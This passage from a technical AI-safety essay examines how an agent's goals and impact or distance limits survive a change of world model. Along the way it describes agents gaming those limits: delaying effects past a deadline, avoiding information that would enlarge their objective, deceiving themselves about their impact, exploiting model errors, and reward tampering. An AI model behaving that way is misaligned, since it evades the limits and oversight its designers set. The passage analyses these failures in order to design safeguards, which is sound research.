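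sum over x of [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the KL divergences for all the states, and each product applies its rightmost term first. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in the two sensor terms. This appears to be a slip, since the explanation beside it matches the version here.) The sum is small when each model can imitate the other well. It has no term for the goal or for distance.

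### A corridor with five places

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move one place left or right, and nothing happens if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

We number the places from 0 at the left, so each number is also the distance from the left end. Three steps right from place 0 lead to the right end in the old model, but not in the new one. No translation map can remove this disagreement, because a map that matches the sensor readings must send new place 0 to old place 0, and the old model then predicts that the agent will see the right end after three steps. Neither model is therefore an exact summary of the other, even though they differ by only one place.

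De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The search found several solutions that no small change could improve. In the best result from ten runs, φ sends new places 0 and 1 to old places 0 and 1, and new places 3 and 4 to old places 2 and 3. It splits new place 2 almost equally between old place 1 (0.503) and old place 2 (0.496). The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

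According to the paper, translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the two ends but overstated for new place 2, which comes back as itself only 28% of the time. Predictions can also go wrong after a single step. An agent that steps right from new place 1 arrives at new place 2, but a prediction made through the old model gives new place 3 a probability of 0.715 and new place 2 only 0.283.

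De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't cover agents whose sensors or actions change, so it would need extending for an agent that gains a new tool. Hill climbing can stop at different solutions, so two runs may translate the same goal differently.

### Two distances to the same place

De Blanc didn't apply the method to remoteness, so the following calculations are new. Suppose the agent starts at the left end, and its objective counts only places within two steps. After discovering the fifth place, it could either count the steps again in the new model or carry the old distances through φ, as it does with values. Carrying them through φ gives new place 2 a distance of 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2, or about 1.5.

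| New place | Matching old place | Steps in the new model | Old distance carried through φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two-step limit allows three places if the agent recounts the steps and four if it carries over the old distances. Both methods rank the places in the same order, so they differ only in where the limit falls.

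With a limit of three steps, the agent keeps its goal only if it carries the old distance over. The right end was three steps away in the old model, just within the limit. If the agent counts again in the new model, the right end is four steps away and the agent loses its only reason to act.

Carried distances can also be very misleading. Suppose the corridor turns out to have 1,000 places. Any map that matches the sensor readings exactly must send all 998 inner places to old places 1 and 2, because only those give different sensor readings from both ends. Every inner place then has a carried distance of at most 2, so a two-step limit would allow a place 998 steps away.

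The agent could translate an objective that already includes the distance limit, rather than translating the distances themselves. With a limit of one step, old place 1 counts and old place 2 doesn't. New place 2 corresponds partly to each, so anything of value there gets about half its normal weight. If the agent had translated the distances first and then applied the limit, new place 2 would get no weight, because its distance of 1.5 steps is over the limit.

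The right version depends on the purpose of the limit. If the designer wants to leave the agent too little time to gain power, the right measure is the number of steps the agent actually has to take. If the designer had a particular stretch of corridor in mind, the carried distances may be closer to the intention. A similar question came up in the comments on Shimi's post, about whether to measure distance in the system's model or a human's, but here both models belong to the same agent at different times.

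### Matching a description to the new model

An agent could keep a description of what it is supposed to care about and look for a match in each new model, instead of translating the old goal. Hibbard (2012) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* for a different reason, to stop agents from deceiving themselves. An agent rewarded for what it observes may prefer to alter its observations, using what Ring and Orseau called a delusion box. Hibbard's agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model.

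The designer doesn't know in advance what this model will contain. If the environment is fully known, as in chess, the designer can write the utility function directly in terms of its states, but this kind of utility function is impossible if nothing is known about the environment. The physical world is partly known, so the designer writes specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent matches them to structures in its model.

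In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, and the agent can observe only two of them. It earns 1 point whenever its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent will very likely learn a model with three variables, in which that description refers to the third. Since the environment is partly random, the agent needs accurate observations to keep track of that variable, so it has no reason to use the delusion box.

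In the corridor, the description "the place where the sensor shows the right end" has exactly one match in each model, so it needs no translation map. "Within two steps of the left end" is also clear in both models. Matching this description means measuring again in the new model, which gives places 0, 1 and 2, whereas de Blanc's method would also admit place 3.

A description may also match nothing, or several things. After the change to the website, "the service" might match none of the short-lived programs or all of them. Hibbard says that an agent whose specifications match nothing may fail, or may keep learning to try to find a match. If only the remoteness limit has no match, the agent may be left with its goal and no limit. This could be more dangerous than having no match for the goal, which leaves the agent with nothing to pursue.

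Hibbard also shows that, under some usual assumptions, an agent won't choose to modify its own utility function. The agent would therefore leave the specification unchanged, but Hibbard expects that what the specification matches may change as the agent learns. If the specification refers to "the agent's own machine" and the operators move the agent to a cluster of 500 machines, the limit may grow to cover the whole cluster even though the wording is the same.

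### Concepts that every new model must contain

Hibbard leaves open how to match specifications to structures. It would help to know which concepts are sure to have a counterpart in a new model, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025; Wentworth is the johnswentworth of the earlier posts) gives conditions for this. The paper considers two models that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*.

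The theorem has two main conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the value of the new model's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent therefore accounts for everything that links the two observations.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the old concept, and so is X₂ alone.

If both conditions hold, the new latent determines the old concept. Anything that can be recovered from either observation alone is information the two share, and the new latent carries all the information they share.

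In a gas that has reached equilibrium, for example, any two well-separated regions have almost the same measured temperature, and their other details are nearly independent once we know that temperature. A new model that explains why the two regions agree must therefore contain the temperature in some form. This suggests that de Blanc's physics example may be easier to solve than it looks, because the agent could recover the temperature from the quantum model without finding anything that corresponds to an atom.

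An old latent that itself satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, among latents that mediate, only natural ones are guaranteed to be translatable. A new model could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. The old latent can be translated into that model only if X₁ alone determines it. A new model could also use X₂ as its latent, so a guarantee of translation requires that X₂ alone determine the old latent too.

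The conditions can also hold approximately. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the concept, in bits, that remains after one observation. The mediation error is a KL divergence. The new latent determines the old concept to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The second batch determines the result of the first to within 0.058 bits. The coin's bias explains the link between the batches exactly, so the mediation error is zero and the bias must determine the result of the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

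### Whether "near" is such a concept

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss remoteness, but we can apply their conditions to it. Path length can't meet them, because it is a property of a model's graph and not a variable that observations could reveal.

Physical nearness does better, but the result depends on which two observations we choose. Suppose "near" means that a machine is in the same building as the agent. If X₁ is the agent's building and X₂ is the machine's, we can't determine from either one alone whether the machine is near the agent, so redundancy fails. The agent can still compare the two observations if it keeps both, but may not be able to if it keeps only a latent.

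Now let X₁ be a record of both machines' locations today and X₂ a record of their locations next month. If the machines don't move, you can tell from either record alone whether they are in the same building. Any new model that explains why the records agree must then contain this fact. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that if part of a system's state almost never changes and the rest gets thoroughly mixed up, the stable part should be an approximate natural latent between early and late states. This favours limits based on fixed locations over limits based on hops, since routes change often.

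The guarantee is weaker when an agent has to infer nearness from indirect evidence. Suppose half of all machines are near, a near machine replies quickly nine times in ten, and a distant machine never does. The uncertainty about whether a machine is near is 1 bit before any reply and 0.24 bits on average after one. If X₁ and X₂ are single replies, a new model is guaranteed to determine nearness only to within 0.48 bits, so it could lose almost half of the information. With three replies in each observation, the figure falls to about 0.01 bits. But this assumes that a near machine's slow replies are independent. If the machine is busy all day, three slow replies are no more informative than one.

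If "near" is not a natural latent, it may still survive a particular change of model, but this is no longer guaranteed. An upgraded agent could then make the same predictions as before and still have no variable that determines which outcomes are near, so testing its predictions wouldn't reveal the loss. The designer would have to check the limit directly, or keep a fixed reference model for measuring distance.

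### Models that only nearly agree

The theorem assumes that both models make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. An old model and its replacement often don't, as the corridor example shows. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, gives an example in which two models make similar predictions but have dissimilar natural latents, which makes natural latents less useful.

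Two agents model a channel that carries a million random bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output and input are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which seems small for a system of this size. But the natural latent is the whole million-bit message for the first agent and empty for the second. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

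If "linked to the agent's machine" were a concept of this kind, 50 bits of evidence, or about six characters of text, could be enough to remove it from the agent's model. One commenter thought such large shifts are reasonable, because a short report of a decisive experiment can change which theory researchers use to describe a brain.

The two agents seem similar mainly because of how the post measures the difference between them. The first gives the event "output equals input" a probability of almost 1 and the second gives it almost 0, so their total variation distance is close to 1, the maximum. A designer who compared models by this distance, as in the checks on effect size, would never have treated these two as nearly the same.

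The post considers a different measure and a different way to construct the latents, which is to randomly redraw each observation given the others. In the example, latents constructed this way still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. The post later adds a general bound for this construction, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

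Resampling also caused a problem in later work. Lorell (2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in a related proof that used KL divergence. The new proof uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed 1 bit. This shows that a result can depend on the choice of error measure, though the mistake was not in the translation theorems described above.

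### Measuring the error of a translation

Recent work on *transportability* offers another way to measure how well one model translates into another. Researchers in this field ask whether the results of an experiment in one population also apply to a different one. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, look for a single map, K, that turns the old model's results into the new model's results under every intervention. The transport error for an intervention i is

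error(i) = D( K(P_old(i)), P_new(i) )

where D is any measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. One can restrict the comparison to chosen outcomes, and then average the error over all the interventions and outcomes of interest.

K needs to stay the same for every intervention. Felekis and colleagues prove that a perfect map always exists for any single intervention, because the map can ignore the old result and produce the new distribution. A map that always gives customers a 5% chance of leaving is perfect when the agent makes the edit, but it fails when the agent doesn't, because the correct figure is then 2%. De Blanc's method meets this requirement because it uses the same φ and ψ for every action.

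When no perfect map exists, Felekis and colleagues use the best available one to calculate an interval for each answer. The interval is certain to contain the correct answer if the new population differs from the old one by no more than an amount the researcher specifies. This could work for a limit on effect size. Suppose the translated model gives an average loading time of 3 seconds with an edit and 1 second without it, each correct to within 0.2 seconds. The effect is then between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. With a threshold of 1 second, the page is within the limit, but with a threshold of 2 seconds, the agent can't tell whether it is.

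It is hard to know how large a difference to allow for. The researchers tested their method on data about tree cover and dissolved oxygen in streams around Portland, where the difference between the old and new streams was 1.165 on their scale. With an allowance of 2, the smallest they tried that exceeded this difference, their narrower type of interval contained the correct answer for all four levels of tree cover. But the allowance that best fitted ordinary observations of the new streams was 0.2, and with it the narrower interval missed all four answers. A more general type of interval did contain them, but was about fourteen times as wide. An agent that set its own allowance from its logs could also set it too low and be confident in a wrong effect size.

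Transport error is therefore usable for effect size when the variables stay the same and only some mechanisms change, such as when customers become less patient. It doesn't resolve an ontological crisis, because Felekis and colleagues assume that both models have the same variables and arrows, so no term can go missing and no path can change length. Their intervals also require linear models and treat the old model as correct, which is doubtful if the agent replaced it for being wrong.

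D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, allow the two models to differ more. They regard every causal model as one subject's imperfect view of the world. Two subjects can share causal knowledge if a more abstract model correctly summarises both of their models. One subject's knowledge is translated up into the shared model and then down into the other's terms. An agent's old and new models could be connected in the same way, even if neither is an abstraction of the other.

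The corridor shows what such a connection might preserve. If the agent moves one step at a time, the two corridors have no useful summary in common. Suppose a summary merges two places, and we keep moving left from both. One reaches the wall at place 0 first, and the other eventually reaches place 1, so the summary must merge those places too. Moving right from them, it must also merge places 1 and 2, and so on until the whole corridor is a single place.

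But suppose the only moves are "walk to the left end" and "walk to the right end". Both corridors then have an exact summary with three states: left end, middle and right end. This summary preserves the goal of standing at the right end but not the number of steps needed to reach it, because in the summary the right end is one move from the left end, however long the corridor is.

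## Writing a limit that withstands a change of model

In the corridor, "within two steps" allowed different places depending on how the agent carried the limit into its new model. A designer can settle this in advance by choosing which model the limit refers to, or by stating the limit in terms that don't depend on a model.

### Five ways to carry a limit over

Suppose the maintenance agent shortens the long server model by removing the file, the restart and the page. In both the long and the shortened model, the customer leaves 30 seconds after the edit. The limit could be two arrows, one minute, or both.

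| Option | Before | After | Does the customer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always measure in the long model | 4 arrows | 4 arrows | No, then no |
| Recompute in each new model | 4 arrows | 1 arrow | No, then yes |
| Translate the old distance | 4 arrows | 4 arrows | No, then no |
| Measure time | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes, then yes |
| Require recomputed arrows and time to agree | 4 arrows, 30 seconds | 1 arrow, 30 seconds | No, then yes |

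Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a fixed reference description to measure how much an AI changes the world. They choose billions of variables in advance and compare the AI's expected effects on them. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. The AI only estimates these variables, so nobody has to measure them. A remoteness limit could similarly use a fixed causal graph, which people could inspect once and which wouldn't change when the agent was upgraded.

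But errors in a fixed model persist. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) derives a bound on how far agents fall short of the best possible score when their training rewards come from a world model. The part of the bound due to the model's bias doesn't shrink with more training. A fixed model also goes out of date, for example when short-lived programs replace the service that the reference graph describes. And the agent still needs a map from its own model to the reference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an advanced system might predict better by changing its own features, which would leave designers with "no control over the granularity".

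Recomputing the limit is simpler and uses the agent's latest knowledge, but then the limit can change whenever the graph does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with rewards computed from an agent's beliefs. One model might store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would encourage opposite behaviour if the agent switched models.

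An agent that foresees such a switch may have a reason to prevent it. For example, a maintenance agent that wants customers to stay might avoid reading logs that would add arrows and remove customers from its objective. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as though its current model will choose all its later actions. The result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

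Translating old distances preserves the limit's original meaning only if there is a good translation map, which the corridor with 1,000 places lacked.

Changing the world model has less effect on a limit stated in measured quantities, such as elapsed time or the change in a named outcome's probability. But an agent can exploit a deadline. Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes "impact shunting", in which an agent delays an effect until the period that counts is over. If an agent loses points only for customers who leave within an hour of its edit, it could schedule the restart for 61 minutes after the edit. The designer could measure the hour from the restart instead, but would need a causal model to know that the edit led to the restart.

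The last option is to count an outcome only if it falls within the limit on each of several measures. Naiff and Goel suggest a similar rule for combining people's opinions, treating an action as high-impact if anyone does. Suppose each of three measures is wrong about an outcome 5% of the time, independently of the others. All three would wrongly include a remote outcome about once in 8,000 cases, but at least one would wrongly exclude a near outcome 14% of the time. The errors won't be independent, however, if all three measures use the same model.

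Excluding too many outcomes from an agent's objective can be unsafe, because the agent then has no reason to prevent harms among them. Disagreement between measures is therefore better used to alert people than to decide what to exclude. The limit seems safest when it uses measured quantities for named outcomes and people can check it against a fixed reference model.

### Removing reasons to use distant things

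Soto's objection applies to all of these options: an agent with only local goals may still use distant things as means to those goals. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses this problem by removing the agent's incentive to act through causal routes that the designer specifies.

They start with what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. Even if the reward leaves beliefs out, the agent has an incentive to change them when doing so helps it earn more reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves that a causal graph allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to something the agent values. For example, a lecturer who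 wants good test results may have an incentive to control attendance by keeping lectures offline, but has no incentive to control illness, which the decision can't affect.

A path-specific objective cuts the route through the delicate variables:

1. Choose a default action.
2. Work out the values the delicate variables would have had after the default action.
3. Calculate the reward for each possible action as though the delicate variables had those values.
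4. Choose the action with the highest reward.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every action as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will take the short way.

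They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks chose articles and earned a point for each click. Users became more likely to return after clicking, and more interested in the topics they saw. This setup rewards a system for making people's tastes more predictable. The researchers treated tastes as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty.

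The paper tested three ways to fill in the tastes: what they would have been after random recommendations, what a simple rule predicted, and what they were at the start. Over 2,000 training steps, repeated with 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Only a graph shows how much the drift slowed. Tastes still drifted, as they did even when a system recommended articles at random.

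Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They say that several earlier safety proposals assume stability without acknowledging it, and that it is hard to prove. Someone must also choose the variables, which is difficult when it is "unclear how to carve up reality".

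A change of model can undo the choice of which variables to treat as delicate, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Suppose an edit to a sales page is worth 8 points, 3 from clearer wording and 5 from misleading customers about a deadline. If customers' beliefs are treated as delicate, the path-specific objective counts only the 3 points. If the agent then drops beliefs from its model, a single arrow runs from the edit to sales. The objective now has nothing to hold fixed, so it counts all 8. Both models give the same total effect for the edit, so testing that effect wouldn't reveal the problem.

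Keeping beliefs in the model may not be enough either. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't determine these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Two models could therefore fit the results of every experiment and still divide the 8 points differently.

### Turner's criteria for impact measures

An *impact measure* scores how much an agent changes the world, so that a designer can penalise large changes. Turner's list of criteria for a good impact measure includes being "representation-agnostic", which means that describing the same world differently shouldn't change the score. Turner later stopped endorsing the list as a way to grade impact measures, but this criterion is a useful test for remoteness measures. Path length fails it, as the long and short server models show.

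Turner's own measure is *attainable utility preservation*. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, whether the change is for better or worse. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on goal i if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. They divide the penalty by a scaling factor, multiply it by a chosen weight, and subtract it from the ordinary reward.

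In the 2018 post, Turner gives this measure a tick for being representation-agnostic. A tick can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true", and the post has no proof of this claim. A reasonable argument for it is that the post's version considers every computable goal defined on the agent's actions and observations, so two models that predict the same observations will give the same penalty, whatever hidden variables they use. But nobody could calculate a penalty over every computable goal, and a new model often predicts different observations.

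The penalty also depends on how finely one divides actions. Suppose opening a door raises an agent's expected score on some goal from 10 to 13, going through it lowers the score to 11, and doing nothing leaves the score unchanged. The penalty is 1 if opening the door and going through it count as one action, but 3 + 2 = 5 if they count as two. Turner acknowledges that dividing actions more finely can only increase the penalty, and leaves open whether a good measure should avoid this.

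In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested, the other goals are random rewards for the states in the agent's model, so the penalty depends on how the model defines those states. Suppose an edit permanently moves the server from one state to another, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The two rewards differ by a third on average, so the edit normally incurs a penalty. If the agent's model merges the two states, they have the same reward and the penalty disappears.

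*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a larger version in a game where agents build patterns of cells and can damage existing ones. The penalty used one extra goal, which came from a neural network trained to compress the agent's view into a single number. On one task, the penalised agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. Replacing the trained network with a random compression raised side effects to the level of another agent that had no penalty. On a second task, where cells appeared at random, the figures were 39% with the trained compression and 52% with the random one.

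Side effects also tended to increase when the network compressed the view into more numbers, perhaps because this made the extra goal harder to learn. So in practice, the measure's results depend on the representation. But these experiments compared separately trained agents, so they don't show what happens when one agent changes its representation partway through a task.

### When training can choose the granularity

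Another danger, if the model is learned, is that training might produce the level of detail that makes a limit easier to satisfy. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for a sale, an edit raises the chance of a sale by 0.03, and only outcomes within two arrows of the edit count. The edit earns nothing in a long model where the sale is four arrows away, but an expected 3 points in a short model where the sale is one arrow away, even if both models predict sales equally well.

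Now suppose developers train the world model and the agent's choices together to minimise

loss = prediction error − w × score

where w is the weight on the score. The short model has the lower loss, by 3w. Training would prefer it even if it predicted slightly worse, as long as the extra prediction error was less than 3w. For losses, the pressure runs the other way. If a departing customer costs 100 points and leaves with a probability of 0.05, the short model subtracts 5 points and the long model subtracts none. Training would therefore favour a coarse description of the route to a gain and a detailed description of the route to a loss.

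Developers could create the same pressure by training several models separately and keeping whichever scores highest. An agent that can alter its own model might also do this deliberately. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent with an impact penalty has an incentive to make itself "believe" its impact is low. They think this is stronger than the usual incentive to tamper with rewards, because a false belief about impact would also free the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. In 2023, they described the literature on this problem as lacking.

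No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether training changes a model's level of detail to bring a wanted outcome within a limit. Recent work does support part of this mechanism by showing that a reward term can reshape a learned model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to a world model's training that biases its imagined futures towards higher rewards. This helped agents explore and improved their results in two existing systems. However, the change was deliberate, and it affected the model's predictions, not its level of detail.

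Agents are also known to exploit a model's errors. *RENEW* (2026) describes how an agent that plans inside a learned model can find transitions the model gets wrong and earn high scores that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out when uncertainty about a model can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Agents could exploit a limit that depends on granularity even if the model's predictions were perfect.

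The closest evidence about choosing a level of detail comes from a human experiment reported in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), in which 70 participants chose how finely to observe flasks while working towards a goal. They chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and gradually moved towards medium, which was sufficient for the goal. A goal can reasonably influence how much detail someone uses, and this becomes dangerous only if the level of detail also determines what counts towards the goal.

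The simplest protection is to train the world model only to predict, and to keep the agent's score from influencing it. Developers should also choose between models without looking at their scores under the limit. Stating the limit in seconds or changes in probability removes the reward for adding or dropping arrows, but predicting the wrong times or probabilities could still raise the score.

### A check to run at each update

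The following procedure combines these precautions with the tests for each measure. The agent should keep using its old model until the check is finished.

1. Before deployment, write down the outcomes that matter, the limit, and a baseline action. Include a way to measure each outcome without using the agent's model, and list any delicate variables that no update may drop. Doing nothing is often a good baseline, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it would crash a car on a motorway.
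2. When a new model arrives, find the counterpart of every listed action, outcome and delicate variable. If one has no counterpart, or several, stop and ask a person.
3. List everything the agent can now do, including plans with several steps and uses of new tools. Compare the predictions of the two models for each, and record the largest difference in any outcome's probability, e. If the new model drops a variable that someone can change, test that change too. Ask a person about any difference larger than an agreed tolerance.
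4. Recalculate each outcome's distance. Ask a person if an outcome has crossed the limit, is too close to call, or is new.
5. Compare the agent's preferred actions under the two models. If they differ although the predictions nearly agree, stop, because the limit itself may have changed.
6. Repeat the comparison with the first model that people approved. If each update can change an effect by 0.005 without raising an alarm, six updates could reduce the customer's effect from 0.03 to zero.

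Suppose the maintenance agent's new model leaves out the restart, which neither the agent nor anyone else can block in this case. A better traceroute tool also finds six hidden routers on the way to the customer. The new model adds an outcome in which a payment at a partner company fails because the page is slow. The baseline is to leave the file alone.

The designer's limit covers outcomes whose probability changes by at least 0.01 within 60 seconds. The table also includes limits of three arrows and 15 hops for comparison.

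| Outcome | Arrows, old and new | Effect, old and new | Time after edit | Hops, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File changes | 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1 second | 0, 0 |
| Page slows | 3, 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 5 seconds | 1, 1 |
| Customer leaves | 4, 3 | 0.030, 0.031 | 30 seconds | 12, 18 |
| Payment fails | none, 3 | none, 0.012 | 45 seconds | none, 20 |

The new model gives the customer a 5.2% chance of leaving with the edit and 2.1% without it, compared with 5% and 2% in the old model. If the operators check all 100 possible edits and find no larger difference, e is 0.002. The models' estimates of any effect they share can then differ by at most 0.004. The effect on the customer is far enough above 0.01 that the customer still counts, and the time limit gives the same answer.

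The other limits would have reversed the agent's decision. As before, the agent gains 1 point for the edit and loses 100 if the customer leaves. With a limit of three arrows, the customer didn't count in the old model, so the agent made the edit. In the new model, the customer counts. The edit is then worth −4.2 points and leaving the file alone −2.1, so the agent leaves it alone. With a limit of 15 hops, the agent used to leave the file alone but would now make the edit. Either reversal should trigger step 5, because the predictions have hardly changed.

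A person needs to decide whether the failed payment counts. It is a new outcome, its effect is only just above the limit, and the value of e doesn't cover it because the old model has no payments to compare. Until then, the agent should put off any edit that depends on that decision, but it can keep working on other tasks. For example, it would leave this file alone whether or not payments count.

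A person could run a trial to test whether the effect exceeds 0.01. Suppose payments fail 1.3% of the time with the edit and 0.1% without it. Measuring the difference to within 0.002, with 95% confidence, would take about 13,300 payments with the edit and as many without. The edit would cause about 160 extra payments to fail, so the agent shouldn't start the trial without permission. Instead of running a trial, the person may prefer to include payments in the objective or forbid edits that could affect them.

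If people have to decide on many outcomes, they may start approving them without much thought. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh on choosing the most informative questions to ask a human overseer about what an AI may change. The agent could likewise ask first about the outcomes that affect the most pending decisions, and postpone asking about an outcome if the answer wouldn't change its plans.
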